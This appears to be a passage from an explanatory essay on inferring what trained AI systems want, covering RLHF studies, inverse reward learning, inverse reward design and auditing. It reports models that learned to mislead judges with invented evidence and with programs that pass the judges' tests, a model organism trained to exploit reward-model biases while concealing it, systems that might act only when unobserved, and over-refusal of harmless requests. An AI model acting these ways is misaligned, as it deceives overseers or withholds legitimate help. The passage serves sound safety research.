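| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. According to the judges' comments, the trained models gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that still passed the judges' own tests.

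These figures are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic. Since the critics reran only one experiment, they have not refuted the other two, but the table is no longer good evidence of what ordinary training does. The arithmetic in the chatbot example doesn't depend on the table.

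### Inferring the goals of a language model

Developers know which reward they used to train a language model, but not which goal the model learned. Several groups have therefore applied IRL to the outputs of trained models to infer that goal.

In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The researchers then paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the model before training, and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. When the researchers used these rewards to train fresh models, the smaller model's rate of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, slightly below the 6.7% achieved with the original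 reward. For the larger model, neither the original nor the recovered reward made much difference.

Even in this simple case, the outputs did not determine a single reward. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward during training. Eight were about equally accurate, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly favoured non-toxic text. The researchers regard this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That helps if the reward will be used to train another model, but it leaves eight candidates for the goal of the model being studied. The method also received pairs that already differed in toxicity, so it could hardly have discovered a goal unrelated to toxicity.

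Some of the same researchers later reported a distribution over rewards instead of a single one. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model with two options, and tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. They split the data into five rounds, updated the distribution after each, and trained a new model on each round's average reward. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by drifting off the topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from the later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true one. Accuracy was a poor guide to how uncertain the reward was. In a separate comparison, inference in one round and in five had similar accuracy, but the distribution was far narrower after five.

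A narrow distribution can still be wrong. A learner that ignores how far the person in the kitchen can reach becomes more confident in its mistake each time the person picks a low cup. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same distribution whether the data arrived in one batch or five, so if both versions in the comparison used the same data, the difference must come from the approximation that Bou and colleagues used. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data, and take this as a sign that the method can identify when its answer is unreliable. Much of that correlation probably follows from the form of the model. The reward is a weighted sum of text features, so any uncertainty about the weights produces more uncertainty about texts with extreme features.

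The largest reconstruction so far among these studies is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They compare a model before and after training with human feedback. If π₀ is the earlier model's policy and π_E the later one's, the recovered reward for an answer τ to a prompt x is

R(x, τ) = β log( π_E(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

where β is the strength of the pull that keeps the later model close to the earlier one. If β is 1 and training made one answer three times as likely and left another unchanged, the first has a reward higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can compute this for every possible answer, so a neural network learns to pick the later model's answer out of a set of five, with the other four from the earlier model.

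Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 (their introduction gives a minimum of 0.89, which their results contradict). GPT-4 preferred the outputs of models trained on the recovered reward to those of the original models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. They then broke the recovered reward into features, identified those unusually active in known examples of bad behaviour, and trained against them. In one test, the share of harmless requests that a model refused fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the share of harmful requests it refused rose slightly.

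The formula measures how training changed the model, so a tendency that was equally strong before and after training cancels out, receives no reward and goes undetected. Answers that neither model gave during the test also provide no evidence. Beigi and colleagues claim only to recover a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact reward used in training. Their method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so somebody must already know what to look for.

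Fine-tuning on example answers, without any ratings, may also involve an inferred reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, this training is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and extracts a reward for each token from the finished model. If fine-tuning does infer a reward, the writers' limits can affect that reward too. A writer who keeps her example answers short because she has forty more to finish may teach the model that short answers are better.

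### Good behaviour without an opportunity

An AI system's behaviour also reflects its restrictions. Its developers may run it without internet access, watch what it does and give it only short tasks. If it never copies files to an outside server, it may not have the goal of doing so, or it may have had no way to. If its good behaviour would disappear when the developers lifted the restrictions, that behaviour is a feasibility-driven adaptation.

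The length of a clean record therefore matters less than the number of opportunities it contains. Suppose developers start with a 10% suspicion that a system has a harmful aim. A system with that aim would act on 20% of the real opportunities it got, and a harmless one would never do so. After 1,000 tasks without an incident:

| Real opportunities among the 1,000 tasks | Probability of a harmful aim |
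|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

The other tasks give no information about the system's aim, just as choosing the low cups gives none about the taste of someone who could not reach the high ones. Even the lower rows may be too optimistic, because a system that could recognise a test, and acted only when it expected to go unnoticed, would pass every test whatever its aim.

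An observer could bring a person a stool, but lifting an AI system's restrictions to see what happens could cause the harm that the restrictions prevent. It is safer to practise on systems whose hidden aims researchers chose themselves. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing that it does so. Four teams of people had investigated an earlier version. Because the researchers know the answer, they can check whether an auditing method finds it. Researchers in the IRL studies above also knew the answer, but they used models that had not been trained to conceal anything, so their success is little evidence of what would happen with a model that behaves differently when it expects an audit.

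### Treating a stated reward as evidence

If an inferred or written reward may be wrong outside its original setting, a system can treat it as evidence of what people want rather than a definitive statement of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this for rewards that a designer writes by hand.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for the robot that fetches the woman's coffee, tests it in summer on paths and grass, and finds that it works. In winter the pond freezes, and the robot can cross the ice. The reward has no term for ice, which amounts to giving it a value of zero, so a robot that maximized the reward as written would cross.

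Inverse reward design asks how likely the designer would have been to write this reward if she had really wanted something else. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work in their tests:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp( β E[ w · φ(ξ) ] )

w̃ holds the weights the designer wrote, such as a penalty for grass, and w holds the weights that reflect what she wants. M is the setting she tested in, and φ(ξ) adds up the features of a route ξ, such as the metres of grass. The average is over the routes that a robot with reward w̃ would take in M. A larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each w.

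The tests had no ice, so any weight on ice would have led to the same routes. Her zero is therefore no evidence about ice, and the robot should still consider that she might love it or hate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this with worst-case planning, in which the robot samples plausible weights and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Suppose walking round the pond is worth 4, crossing is worth 4.5 before counting the ice, and the sampled values for ice are −10, 0 and 10. The worst case for crossing is −5.5, which is below 4, so the robot walks round.

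"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in simulated grid worlds where the designer had forgotten about lava. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and a target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Avoiding lava became much harder when a classifier first sorted all terrain into the familiar types, because it sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

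A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Rewards are also relative, so the worst case depends on what the robot compares each route with. If it compares routes with staying where it is, it will tend not to move at all when it is very uncertain.

This caution protects against only one of the two errors. A cautious system learning from the manager's records would leave the private accounts alone, as she wants, but it would probably also keep to 20 applications, because it cannot rule out that she prefers a small sample. The system would do better to weigh the stakes. Suppose reading every application is worth 5 if she only lacked time and −1 if she meant to read few, while searching the private accounts is worth 1 if she only lacked time and −20 if she objects. The system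 should then read all the applications unless it is more than 83% sure that she meant to read few, and search the accounts only if the chance that she objects is below 5%. But someone has to supply these values, which are part of what the system is trying to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be key to using this uncertainty well.

The method fails if no candidate reward comes close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what the designer wants. The robot would still compute probabilities and a worst case, but all the rewards it considered would be wrong. The method also needs an accurate description of the original setting, including what people were able to do there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested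 it with simulated designers, who did not make the systematic mistakes that people make, and left experiments with people for later.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) objects that such methods never define what makes a reward misspecified. It proposes that a reward is misspecified when the resulting behaviour fails to meet the user's expectations. A designer can check this, but people's expectations can also reflect their limits. The person in the kitchen may not expect anyone to bring her the high cup, so a robot that brought the low one would meet her expectations.

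### Ignoring corrections that fit no hypothesis

A robot can sometimes detect that none of its candidate objectives captures what a person wants. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a robot arm that carries a cup past a person. She pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's candidate objectives include the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

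Bobu and colleagues ask whether her push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot can describe. If u is her push and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, the estimate of how well the robot's features explain it is

β̂ = k / ( 2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )

where k is the number of directions in which she can push. Take k = 2, and suppose she pushes 4 units sideways and 1 unit down. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. If she had pushed only half a unit sideways, β̂ would be 4. The robot uses labelled examples to turn this number into a probability that the correction concerned something it knows about, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

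They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person did four tasks, correcting the height of a cup in two and its angle in the other two. In one task of each kind, the robot could not represent the feature being corrected. In those tasks, the new method brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001). In the others there was no significant difference, so the added caution did no measurable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning. But they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense, since it had avoided learning something false but had not learned what they wanted. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), extends the approach to demonstrations and has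 the same restriction.

The person's own limits can make this test err in both directions. Someone with a stiff shoulder might want the cup lower but be able to push only at an angle. Her correction would look inefficient, so the robot would disregard it. The test would not flag the person in the kitchen, because it detects behaviour that no candidate explains, and a candidate that has absorbed the constraint explains that person's behaviour very well.

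### Keeping several hypotheses

Another safeguard is to learn several rewards and act on what they have in common. In the test with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues trained five reward networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. Every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. Where the comparisons gave little information, one network might assign a high value to an unvisited spot by accident, but the others usually did not, so the average stayed low. The researchers caution that averaging worked in a simple environment and may not work at a larger scale.

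Averaging removes errors that differ from one network to the next, but not an assumption that they all share. Suppose a learner in the kitchen considers three hypotheses, that the person prefers the low cup by 1, 3 or 6 units, and starts with equal confidence in each. All three assume that she can reach both shelves. After she takes the low cup 20 times, their probabilities are 0.1%, 28% and 71%. The learner is still uncertain how much she prefers the low cup, but bringing her that cup is the best action under every hypothesis, so even worst-case planning would not make it hesitate.

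Adding a fourth hypothesis, that she prefers the high cup by 1 unit but cannot reach it, changes this. If all four hypotheses are equally likely at first, the fourth has a probability of 43% after the same 20 cups. The robot should still bring the low cup if it must act at once, because bringing the high one would be a larger mistake under the other hypotheses. But finding out whether she can reach the shelf, and which cup she would take if she could, is now worth up to 0.43 units of reward to her per cup on average. The robot should therefore ask her, unless asking is a great nuisance.
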